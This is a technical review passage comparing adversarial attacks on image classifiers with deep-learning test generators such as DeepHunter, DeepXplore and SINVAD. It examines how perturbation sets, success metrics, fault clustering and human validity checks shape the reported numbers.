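|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

The grid was by far the strongest search, and the gradient did badly. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy about as much as a single random transformation. Ten random draws beat the gradient on all three datasets. The accuracy loss from ten draws was 81% of the grid's on CIFAR-10, 63% on ImageNet and 35% on MNIST, while the loss from the gradient was between 27% and 33% of the grid's.

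Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift to see why. It had many separate peaks, most of them low, so a search that only climbs gets stuck on the nearest one. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but wide flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, had found that PGD inside an epsilon-ball reached similar losses from very different starting points. A grid search is practical for an angle and two shifts, but not for pixels. A small colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so a grid with only two settings for each would have $2^{3072}$ points.

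The angles at which a network misclassified a picture did not form a single range, so a tester who finds that the network is right at 10 and 20 degrees can't assume that it is right at 15. Combining shifts with rotations also lowered accuracy further than either did alone. On MNIST, accuracy was 89.8% under the full grid of shifts, 71.0% under the grid of rotations, and 26.0% under both together.

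Rotating a picture cuts off its corners, and perhaps the object with them, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures on a black canvas large enough that nothing was cut off. They also retrained the networks on these pictures. Accuracy under the grid was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and fell to 15.4% on ImageNet.

Adding an epsilon-ball attack to a rotation and shift reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects, so neither could substitute for the other. A tester who randomly rotates pictures is therefore doing a decent search of a set of images that PGD, as normally run, never searches, although the grid results show that ten random tries can miss many failures.

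### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, took the attacker seriously as a person with something to gain, and asked who would have to keep the changes small. They sorted attackers by what they may submit:

- **A change nobody can detect, to an input the attacker did not choose.** Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example.
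- **Any change that preserves the content of such an input.** Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a screen, because the viewers want to see the fight and do not mind.
- **Any input that does not arouse suspicion.** An advertisement might carry a hidden command to a voice assistant while the owner is in the room.
- **Any input with a required content.** Spam must deliver its advertisement, and malware must still work.
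- **Any input at all.** A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can hold up whatever works.

An attacker may well prefer a less noticeable change, but if an invisible one fails, the attacker can use a visible one or start from a different picture. The usual example in papers on small changes is a doctored stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Signs also blow over, so the car has to cope with a missing one anyway. Carlini and colleagues, whose group, like Gilmer's, includes Goodfellow, concede that real attackers may have little financial reason to attack self-driving cars.

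Like the boxing pirate, DeepHunter and DeepXplore start from a given image and may change it visibly as long as its content is preserved. Gilmer and colleagues call these the most restrictive rules that still seemed easy to justify on security grounds. If realism is the standard, the tester's perturbation set is easier to justify.

Gilmer and colleagues illustrated the point with a small experiment on the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on MNIST. That network was then the best defence available, and nobody had broken it within its stated limit of 0.3 per pixel. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background of each digit, by as much as they liked, the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a straight line across the digit at a random angle. This very crude test generator needed no gradient, no access to the weights and no training data, and it took a median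 of six tries to cause a mistake. Mądry and colleagues had never claimed that the network would withstand such changes, so neither result was a break as Carlini and colleagues define it, but a person would still have read the digits.

Gilmer and colleagues' most provocative example is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures and waits for the network to get one wrong. Any network with errors on its test set is vulnerable, and many published defences made test accuracy worse. They concluded that a defence which raises test error should be presumed to make a system less secure.

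Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented in a section under his own name. An attacker cares whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and the overall number of errors may say little about that. FGSM produces just one altered picture per seed, a vanishingly small part of the ball, yet on most undefended networks that picture is very likely to be an error. He proposed weighing accuracy with and without an attacker by how often one is expected:

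$$(1-p)\,A_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,A_{\text{attacked}}$$

where $p$ is the share of inputs that come from an attacker and each $A$ is an accuracy. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defence called adversarial logit pairing was worth having over no defence only if $p$ was at least 7.1%. Setting $p$ to 1 gives the usual robustness score. Setting it to 0 gives ordinary test accuracy. Goodfellow thought both extremes unrealistic for most systems, and his weighting seems the more useful way to put the question, although few developers could say what their $p$ is. It also depends on which attack supplies $A_{\text{attacked}}$, so it doesn't escape the argument about perturbation sets.

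### Average damage

Removing the adversary need not mean removing the alterations. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measure how a classifier $f$ copes on average with changes that nobody has aimed at it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

Here $C$ is a collection of corruptions, weighted roughly by how often they occur in the world. They contrast this with adversarial robustness, which they write as

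$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

with $b$ a small budget. Read literally, this minimum picks one change $\delta$ for all pictures at once. Attacks such as PGD choose a separate one for each picture, which is harsher still.

Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four of blur, weather effects such as snow, frost and fog, and digital effects such as pixelation and heavy JPEG compression. The designers fixed all 75 variants in advance and discourage researchers from training on them. To account for some corruptions being harder than others, they add up a network's error rates over the five severities of each type and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error.

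On this scale AlexNet scores 100% by definition and ResNet-50, a much better classifier, scores 76.7%. Most of that improvement came from better accuracy in general. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that the corruptions added, ResNet-50 scored 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet, so years of progress in classifying clean photographs had not reduced the accuracy that networks lose when images are corrupted.

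A companion set, ImageNet-P, uses short sequences in which each frame differs slightly from the last, for example by sliding the picture one pixel to the left. The score is how often the network's label changes from one frame to the next. Like DeepHunter's check, this compares the network's outputs with each other, so it needs no correct label. In sequences where the picture gradually changed in scale, ResNet-18's label changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

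Testers have used averages as well. Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, adopted the rotations and shifts of Engstrom and colleagues but scored each picture by "neighbour accuracy", the share of its variants, including the original, that the network gets right. If the network is right on the original and on four of five other variants, the score is 5/6, or 83.3%. With a threshold of 75%, Zhong and colleagues would call that picture strong, but an attacker would count it as a success because the network gets one variant wrong.

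Random testing and the attack use the same perturbation set, but their results differ because random testing measures the average case and the attack measures the worst case. Suppose a fifth of the grid points for some picture cause an error. A single random draw from the grid misses them 80% of the time, ten independent draws miss them 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$), and a search of the full grid always finds them. With enough draws, the random tester therefore approaches the attacker's result. If only one grid point in a billion caused an error, taking more draws would not help in practice.

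Gilmer et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors on randomly corrupted pictures and errors that an attacker finds are two signs of the same underlying weakness. For a linear classifier, the connection is exact. Suppose the classifier errs 1% of the time when independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to each of a picture's $n$ pixel values. The lowest 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the boundary between the classes must be $2.33\sigma$ from the original picture. A typical noisy picture is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ away, or about $55\sigma$ for 3,072 pixel values. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy picture is, even though the classifier is right on 99% of noisy pictures. This is at best an approximation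 for deep networks, but it suggests that the error rate a tester measures and the smallest change an attacker needs can give much of the same information when both concern the same kind of change.

Riccio and Tonella argue that generators which alter pixels directly, such as DeepXplore and DLFuzz, mostly imitate a malicious attacker making imperceptible changes. Such images seldom arise in use unless the camera is faulty, so they consider these tools better suited to security testing than to functional testing, which checks whether a system does its job. Their description of the changes fits DLFuzz, which adds faint noise aimed at a particular network, but it fits DeepXplore less well. DeepXplore's lighting rule brightens or darkens the whole image, and brightness is one of the 15 corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich chose because they are very common in camera images. A tool that edits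 pixels can therefore still produce images that occur in normal use.

Faint noise doesn't necessarily belong to security research either. Judging by the evidence Gilmer and colleagues collected, a real attacker would rarely need it. It may be more useful for finding out how badly a network can behave, which is the reason Carlini and colleagues give for using attacks where no attacker exists.

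## Do bug counts and attack success rates measure the same thing?

Testers usually report how many failures a tool found, and attack researchers report the share of seeds on which an attack succeeded. A reader can convert one number into the other only if the tool reports at most one failure per seed and the tester gives the number of seeds. DeepXplore nearly meets the first condition, because it moves on to another seed as soon as the networks it compares give different outputs. DeepHunter, however, can report any number of failures for each seed.

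### Four measures and their denominators

Let $S$ be a set of seeds that the network $f$ classifies correctly, and let $T(x)$ be the altered images that a tool generates from seed $x$. Each altered image inherits its seed's label $y$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The bug count is then

$$\text{bug count} = \sum_{x \in S} \sum_{x' \in T(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y]$$

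It has no denominator, so it can grow for as long as the tool runs. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, divide it by the number of generated images to get the misclassification ratio:

$$\text{misclassification ratio} = \frac{\text{bug count}}{\sum_{x \in S} |T(x)|}$$

The attack success rate counts each seed once, however many of its altered images fail, and its denominator is the number of attacked seeds:

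$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max_{x' \in T(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y]$$

For robust accuracy the denominator is the whole labelled test set $D$, including the pictures that the network already gets wrong:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \; \min_{x' \in T(x) \cup \{x\}} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y]$$

If the seeds are all the images in $D$ that the network classifies correctly, measured robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. This is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an untried image might still cause an error.

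Carlini and colleagues recommend that researchers who run several attacks take the worst result for each picture, then average over the pictures. Averaging each attack's results separately and reporting only the strongest attack can greatly understate the error rate. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) illustrates this with an invented case in which two attacks each cause errors on a different half of the examples. Either attack alone gives an error rate of 50%, while taking the worst result for each example gives 100%.

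All four measures assume that an output is either right or wrong, but whether a steering angle counts as wrong depends on the tolerance the tester chooses. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the error counts at eleven tolerances between 0 and 25 degrees to avoid relying on a single one.

### Thousands of failures from a few seeds

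If a network mislabels an image, it usually mislabels many nearly identical images too, because its scores change little when one pixel changes slightly. In the earlier linear example with 100 pixels, an attacker who moves every pixel by 0.10 along the gradient signs brings the total from 0.5 to −0.5. Moving one of those pixels by another 0.01 changes the total by only 0.001, so the label stays wrong. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values, there are up to 6,144 other images that differ by one brightness level in one value, and almost 19 million that differ by one level in two values. If the network mislabels the photograph by a wide margin, it also mislabels nearly all of these, and a tool could report each one as a new bug.

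Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter on MobileNet, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, starting from 500 seed images. In 24 hours, DeepHunter found 16,600 failures with one coverage score and 1,500 with another. The larger count averages 33 failures per seed, but those failures could have come from all 500 seeds or from a few dozen.

Suppose a network gets 100 of the 125 pictures in a test set right, and two tools use those 100 as seeds. Tool A generates 20,000 altered images and finds 5,000 failures, all from the same 4 seeds. Tool B returns one altered image per seed, and the network gets 95 of them wrong.

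| Measure | Denominator | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug count | none | 5,000 | 95 |
| Misclassification ratio | generated images | 5,000/20,000 = 25% | 95/100 = 95% |
| Attack success rate | attacked seeds | 4/100 = 4% | 95/100 = 95% |
| Robust accuracy | all test pictures | 96/125 = 76.8% | 5/125 = 4% |

Tool A finds more than 50 times as many bugs as tool B, but tool B's attack success rate is almost 24 times as high. If tool A stopped at the first failure for each seed, its bug count would fall from 5,000 to 4, even with the same network and perturbation set.

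The misclassification ratio depends on which images testers count, and they can disagree about that. If tool B tried 40 images per seed and only the last one ever failed, counting them all would lower its ratio from 95% to 2.4%. If tool A had spread its 20,000 images evenly, each seed would have received 200, and four seeds could have supplied at most 800 of its 5,000 failures. It must have generated more images from those four, as a fuzzer can, so its 25% is not the average error rate that evenly spread random changes would give.

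Tool A may still be worth running. If the four seeds on which it causes errors are among the five where tool B found nothing, the two tools together cause errors on 99 seeds, and robust accuracy drops to 0.8%. A tester would notice this only by comparing the tools' results seed by seed.

*CAGFuzz* (2019) compares the number of errors from FGSM, an attack, with the numbers from DeepHunter, DeepXplore and its own generator. FGSM makes one image per seed at a given strength, so its count cannot exceed the number of seeds. DeepHunter's count has no such limit unless the tester sets one.

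### Failures and faults

Software engineers distinguish a failure, which is one wrong output, from the fault that causes it. A program that reserves too little memory for its input will crash on any input that is too long, so one fault can produce an unlimited number of failures.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) measured how far the number of crashing inputs can exceed the number of faults. The study took 57,044 inputs that crashed cxxfilt, a program that decodes names in compiled code, and ran them on 812 successive versions of the program to find the change that stopped each crash. A popular fuzzer's rule had treated all these inputs as unique, but nine fixes stopped every crash. One fault had caused 31,103 of the crashes and another only two. Counting crashes also distorted the comparison between two fuzzers. AFLFast found significantly more crashing inputs than AFL, but its lead in faults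 fell just short of significance ($p = 0.066$).

Fuzzing researchers usually group crashes automatically, for example by the function calls in progress when the program failed. In the cxxfilt experiment, this left 595 groups for nine faults, far fewer than 57,044 but still about 66 times the number of faults. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) states that "a bug is not a failing input" and uses this kind of grouping.

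Engineers repair a neural network by retraining it, which can change all its weights at once, so they can't identify a fault by the edit that removes it, as they could with a faulty line of code. In *DeepGD* (2023), Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues nevertheless argue that many wrong predictions share a cause, so error rates can mislead anyone comparing sets of tests. They estimate the number of faults with a method from their earlier paper, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021).

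The method starts with every picture in the training and test sets that the network gets wrong. A separate network, VGG-16, reduces each picture to 512 numbers that describe its content, and the researchers add the correct label and the wrong one. One algorithm compresses these 514 numbers into fewer dimensions, and another looks for dense groups of points. Each group counts as one fault. The researchers treat pictures that belong to no group as noise and discard them.

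The method found 85 clusters for a digit classifier with 1,215 errors on the MNIST test set, 147 for a house-number classifier with 3,009 test errors, and 177 for a ResNet-20 with 1,384 test errors on CIFAR-10. The network with the most test errors therefore did not have the most estimated faults, although comparisons across datasets are loose.

To check whether the pictures in a cluster failed for a common reason, the researchers retrained a network on its original data plus 85% of one cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15%. They did this for the ten largest clusters on each of two CIFAR-10 networks. The clusters contained only pictures that the original network had misclassified, so its accuracy on them was zero. After retraining, the first network correctly classified 66.64% of the held-out pictures from the same cluster, compared with 27.74% of pictures from other clusters. For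 the second network, the figures were 69% and 29.8%.

The gap shows that the clusters group pictures that benefit from the same retraining. It is weaker evidence that the errors in a cluster share a cause, because training on some pictures tends to help with similar ones whatever caused the errors. The 28% is hard to interpret without a control. The clusters contain only pictures that the original network got wrong, so a network retrained with no added failures would probably get some of them right by chance. The number of clusters also depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size, which the researchers chose partly by standard measures of how well the clusters separate.

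If the method were applied to attacks and PGD succeeded on nearly every seed, the failing images would be near-copies of the whole test set, and clustering them by content might only recover the kinds of picture in that set. The 2021 experiments checked for this problem and found no significant positive correlation between the number of fault clusters in a sample of test pictures and the number of clusters of any kind. But those networks failed on only about one picture in six or eight, so the check doesn't show what would happen when almost every picture fails.

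Testers still use the method for lack of a better one. *CAFD* (2026) uses it and calls failure rates "highly misleading" for comparing ways to select tests. Zhang and colleagues report the numbers of errors and clusters separately. This seems safer, because a reader who distrusts the clusters can still use the error count.

### DeepHunter against PGD

Yan and colleagues compared a test generator, DeepHunter, directly with an attack, PGD. For each of eight networks, they generated 1,000 images with each method. The last two columns give the largest change to any pixel in an image, averaged over the images.

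| Data | Network | Wrong on DeepHunter's images | Wrong on PGD's images | DeepHunter's change | PGD's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 92.5% | 100% | 0.986 | 0.3 |
| MNIST | LeNet-4 | 90.0% | 100% | 0.983 | 0.3 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 84.3% | 100% | 0.963 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 94.4% | 88.7% | 3.114 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 94.4% | 99.8% | 3.242 | 0.031 |
| House numbers | SADL-1 | 61.7% | 100% | 0.689 | 0.031 |
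| House numbers | SADL-2 | 92.4% | 99.9% | 0.714 | 0.031 |
| House numbers | SADL-3 | 64.4% | 100% | 0.675 | 0.031 |

PGD caused more errors on seven of the eight networks, and its changes to the images were much smaller on all of them. Yan and colleagues report misclassification ratios but call them attack success rates. The two measures normally agree for PGD, because it returns one image per seed, but they can differ as widely for DeepHunter as they do for tool A.

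The choice of images greatly affects the error rate. In a later experiment, Yan and colleagues list the accuracy of retrained networks and the change from the original ones, so we can calculate the original accuracy. On images that they again label as DeepHunter's, the original LeNet-1 has an accuracy of 87.9%, or an error rate of about 12%, against 92.5% in the comparison with PGD. For VGG-16, the error rate is about 43%, against 94.4%. Yan and colleagues do not explain the difference. One set may consist mainly of images that the fuzzer selected and the other of everything it generated, but that is a guess.

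The same subtraction casts doubt on DeepHunter's one win. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to suspect that a gradient attack could be improved when a search without gradients beats it. Their advice assumes that both methods search the same set, and here they did not. But in the later experiment PGD left the original VGG-16 with an accuracy of only 1.2%, so the 88.7% in the table is probably not the best PGD can do on that network.

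Another problem is that neither column of distances fits the limit Yan and colleagues say they gave both methods, which is DeepHunter's default of 0.2 of the pixel range. PGD's values are the usual limits in attack research (0.031 is 8 levels out of 255). DeepHunter's values are far above 0.2, which Yan and colleagues attribute to its rotations and other movements. This explains values up to 1, because the limit does not cover movements.

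It doesn't explain 3.114 and 3.242. On a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel can change by more than 1, so these CIFAR-10 distances must be on some other scale. The CIFAR-10 networks may take standardised pixel values, calculated by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The standard deviation in CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the pixel range, so 3.114 would correspond to a change of about 0.78 on the 0-to-1 scale. If so, and if PGD's 0.031 is on the 0-to-1 scale, DeepHunter's changes were about 25 times as large as PGD's, rather than the 100 times that the table's figures imply.

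The different limits on image changes do not explain PGD's lead on colour images. PGD's limit of 8 levels is well within what DeepHunter accepts, so PGD caused more errors on four of the five colour networks while choosing from a smaller set of images. Both sets of figures also rely on the assumption that every altered image keeps its seed's label, which is less safe for DeepHunter's larger changes.

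In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same three datasets and on EuroSAT, a set of higher-resolution satellite images. They added FGSM as a second gradient method and tested 13 combinations of network and dataset. The gradient methods again had significantly higher misclassification ratios ($p < 0.001$). Such a low $p$ is good evidence that the difference was not due to chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference.

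Yang and colleagues also asked whether DeepHunter did worse because some of its transformations are less effective. They compared a version limited to changes in pixel values, such as brightness and noise, with one limited to blurring and movements, and found no significant difference ($p = 0.45$). This doesn't support the idea that rotations and blurring explain DeepHunter's worse results, so the untargeted search is a more likely reason.

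### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Neither experiment isolates the quality of the search, because each method kept its own perturbation set. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when two attack success rates are comparable. The paper is about attempts to make language models comply with harmful requests, but its reasoning also applies to image classifiers. A success rate estimates an underlying probability, so comparing two rates makes sense if the probabilities are comparable and each rate estimates its own probability well. The paper's medical analogy is that nobody would judge a new treatment by setting its two-year survival rate against the old treatment's three-year rate.

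One of their main examples is the number of attempts. An attack that succeeds on 5% of independent tries succeeds at least once in 50 tries about 92% of the time, so its best-of-50 result looks far stronger than the single-try result of an equally good attack. PGD with many random restarts has the same advantage over PGD with one, and a fuzzer that returns to a seed hundreds of times has the same advantage over both.

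A fair test of two searches would start both from the same correctly classified seeds, count each seed once, and give both the same perturbation set. For example, random noise and PGD can share an epsilon-ball, and a fuzzer that rotates pictures can be compared with a grid search over the same angles. The result must also include the limit on change. Carlini and colleagues point out that with no limit, any working attack should reach 100% success, if only by turning the picture into one of another class. They recommend plotting the success rate against the permitted change or, for attacks without a limit, reporting how much change each error required.

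Running two fuzzers for longer can reverse their ranking. In one experiment in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, AFLFast was significantly ahead of AFL after six hours, but AFL was significantly ahead after 24. The paper recommends runs of at least 24 hours, repeated trials, and plots of performance over time.

Measuring time alone favours whoever has the faster computer or the better code, so a comparison should also fix the number of model queries, meaning the number of times the tool runs the network. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) plots attack success against this number. Query counts are also imperfect because they leave out some computation, such as the backward pass that PGD uses to calculate the gradient at each step and DeepHunter's recording of neuron activations.

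Fixed budgets are suitable for comparing tools, but they can mislead when the aim is to measure a network's robustness. Carlini and colleagues argue that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. They recommend increasing the number of steps until doubling it no longer raises the success rate. A tool that finds the most errors in 1,000 queries may be the right choice for a nightly test run and still overestimate robust accuracy.

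## How many generated failures are real failures?

When a network's label for a generated image differs from the seed's label, the network has failed if the image still clearly shows what the seed showed. But the image may now clearly show something else, such as a 5 that has turned into a 6, and then the network's answer may be right. The image may also show nothing that belongs to the task. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A photograph of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier, although the classifier will still label it as an animal. A valid input need not be realistic, since a crudely edited picture of a dog is still recognisably a dog.

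A failure is real only if the input is valid and keeps its seed's label. Suppose a tool reports $N$ failures and two people look at each one. Let $a$ be the share on which they agree, $v$ the share of those that are valid, and $k$ the share of the valid ones that keep their label. Then

$$\text{confirmed failures} = N \times a \times v \times k$$

Shares of 80% at each stage would leave only 51% of the reported failures.

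### Automated checks

Asking people is slow, so testers have tried to automate the check for whether an input is valid. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, trained a variational autoencoder on the same images as the classifier under test. Such an autoencoder reconstructs familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, so they treated a poor reconstruction as a sign of an invalid input. To set the threshold, they took images that were certainly invalid, using pictures of clothing for the digit classifiers and CIFAR-10 photographs for the house-number classifiers, and chose the value that best separated them from valid images.

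They applied this check to tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that combines running the network with symbolic analysis to reach uncovered neurons. Across eight networks, an average of 42% of the tests were invalid. On MNIST, DeepXplore's rule for covering part of the image produced more than 90% invalid tests, while its rule for blacking out small squares produced less than 1%. The check rejected every test from DeepConcolic.

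Coverage scores did not reveal which tests were invalid. In 72% of comparisons, the invalid tests covered at least as much of the network as the valid ones. But a third of the comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests, so they counted toward the 72% automatically. Without them, the published coverage figures give about 59%, with 84% for DeepXplore and 34% for DLFuzz. The sets also differed in size, and larger sets tend to cover more. One example with equal-sized sets used a network with 52 neurons. DeepXplore's first 100 valid tests covered 69.2% of the neurons, and its first 100 invalid tests covered 67.3%. Adding the invalid tests to the valid ones raised coverage to 80.8%, so a tester who looked only at the score would have taken them for an improvement.

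Dola and colleagues then added the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search favoured familiar-looking images as well as errors. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on house numbers, and cut the average time per valid test from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. But the same autoencoder was used to guide the search and to check whether the tests were valid, so the gain might be smaller with a different validity check.

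There is good reason to suspect that the share of tests rejected depends on which model is used for the check. The autoencoder rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's MNIST tests on three of the networks and less than 1% on the fourth. When Dola and colleagues replaced it with PixelCNN++, another kind of generative model, the new check rejected all the tests. Both checks separated digits from clothing almost perfectly, but that is evidently a poor guide to how they will treat a digit with faint noise on it.

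### What people saw

Riccio and Tonella used human assessors to evaluate both the generators and the automated checks. They ran five generators on up to three datasets, modifying DeepXplore to look for errors in a single network. They collected 100 failures per tool on each of MNIST and a house-number dataset, and 20 per tool on ImageNet. To keep the cost down, they used only images of the digit 5 or of pizza as seeds. They recruited 220 assessors online and had two assess each image, either by choosing a class or by saying that the image did not belong to the task. The later percentages exclude images on which the two disagreed.

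The table shows the failures at each stage. The last column is approximate because it is the published rate of label preservation multiplied by the number of valid images. "Feature Perturbations" is the tool by Dunn and colleagues that alters the activations inside a generative network.

| Data | Tool | Reported | Assessors agreed | Valid | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 100 | 93 | 75 | 69 |
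| MNIST | DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 100 | 96 | 96 | 56 |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 94 | 93 | 50 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 100 | 96 | 96 | 89 |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 100 | 68 | 52 | 41 |
| House numbers | DLFuzz | 100 | 73 | 70 | 35 |
| House numbers | SINVAD | 100 | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| House numbers | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 75 | 61 | 28 |
| House numbers | DeepJanus | 100 | 76 | 46 | 4 |
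| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 20 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 20 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

SINVAD's results on house numbers show that a test generator can have a high validity rate but produce few confirmed failures. Of 100 reported failures, the assessors agreed on 74 and judged 67 of those valid, a rate of 90%. But only 9% of the 67 still showed a 5, the original digit, which leaves about 6 confirmed failures. The other 61 were recognisable house numbers that now showed a different digit, and the network may have classified some of them correctly. Even if all 26 disputed images were real failures, the total would be about 32.

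By contrast, about 98 of 100 DLFuzz failures on MNIST were confirmed. Its faint noise leaves a handwritten digit as readable as before. DeepXplore's lighting rule turned some digits almost completely white or black, and Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the total change because small steps can add up. They attribute SINVAD's poor results to the fact that it lets latent values go outside the range seen in training, which Feature Perturbations does not allow. Even with that limit, Feature Perturbations kept the label on only 54% of valid MNIST digits. Dunn and colleagues noted that more computation per test could raise their own figure of about 80%.

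On average, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. The generators may not be responsible for all of this loss. The pictures are small and blurry, and some include neighbouring digits. Apart from one obvious picture in each survey as an attention check, the assessors judged only generated images, so their error rate on ordinary house numbers is unknown. DLFuzz's noise seems unlikely to have turned half of its valid 5s into other digits, and human error plausibly explains part of that result. But human error can hardly explain SINVAD's rate of only 9%, because assessors looking at the same kind of picture found the label intact in 79% of DeepXplore's valid images.

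The automated checks passed 84% of inputs as valid and agreed with people 78% of the time, but they erred in both directions. Dola and colleagues' check passed only 37% of DLFuzz's MNIST digits, although human assessors rated as valid every digit they agreed on. MNIST digits have a completely black background, so a little noise makes an image unlike anything in the training data without making it harder to read. On ImageNet, the checks passed all of SINVAD's images, including four that both assessors rejected. The 42% from Dola and colleagues is therefore better read as a rate of unfamiliar images than of meaningless ones. Neither check tests whether an image keeps its original label, such as whether a 5 still looks like a 5.

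### More failures, fewer real ones

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, removed one source of confusion by using the same genetic algorithm with three kinds of generative model. Besides a variational autoencoder (VAE), they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones, and a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in many steps. Each model supplied 100 seeds, and the search used those that the classifier labelled as expected. They kept latent values within the range seen in training, and 364 people judged the results. With the larger of two starting step sizes, the confirmed and reported failures were:

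| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

On house numbers, the diffusion model reported the most failures and had the fewest confirmed. On CIFAR-10 it was far ahead on both counts, with 37 confirmed failures against the GAN's 5. (Maryam and colleagues describe this as up to 32 times more, but 32 is the difference; the ratio is 7.4.)

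The step size matters in a similar way. With the smaller step, the three models together reported 135 failures on house numbers, of which people confirmed 27. A step ten times as large raised the reported total to 244, but people still confirmed only 27. On MNIST, however, the larger step raised the confirmed total from 13 to 90, and Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or labels across all the models.

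Maryam and colleagues report lower validity percentages than Riccio and Tonella partly because they keep disputed images in the denominator, while Riccio and Tonella remove them. If Riccio and Tonella had kept them, SINVAD's validity on house numbers would be 67% instead of 90%. Counts of confirmed failures avoid this problem.

A perfect success rate can be a sign that a tool is generating invalid inputs. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four tools, including SINVAD and DeepHunter. On ImageNet, SINVAD caused an error on 100% of seeds, while the other three tools caused errors on between 32% and 43%, but some of SINVAD's images were plain black. SINVAD was not designed for ImageNet, and its autoencoder could not handle large photographs, so this is a failure of the study's adaptation more than of the original tool.

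Mzoughi and colleagues measured naturalness with LPIPS rather than human judgments. LPIPS compares the features another network extracts from the original and altered images, and they treated a low distance as a sign of naturalness. SINVAD scored 0.94 on ImageNet, against 0.22 for DeepHunter, so the black images did register as unnatural. They report that higher success rates generally came with less natural images, though there were exceptions. AdvGAN, which trains a network to produce attacks in one pass, had both the highest success rate on MNIST (99.1%) and the lowest distance (0.12). A small distance from the original is only indirect evidence that the label still applies, because a short stroke can turn one digit into another.

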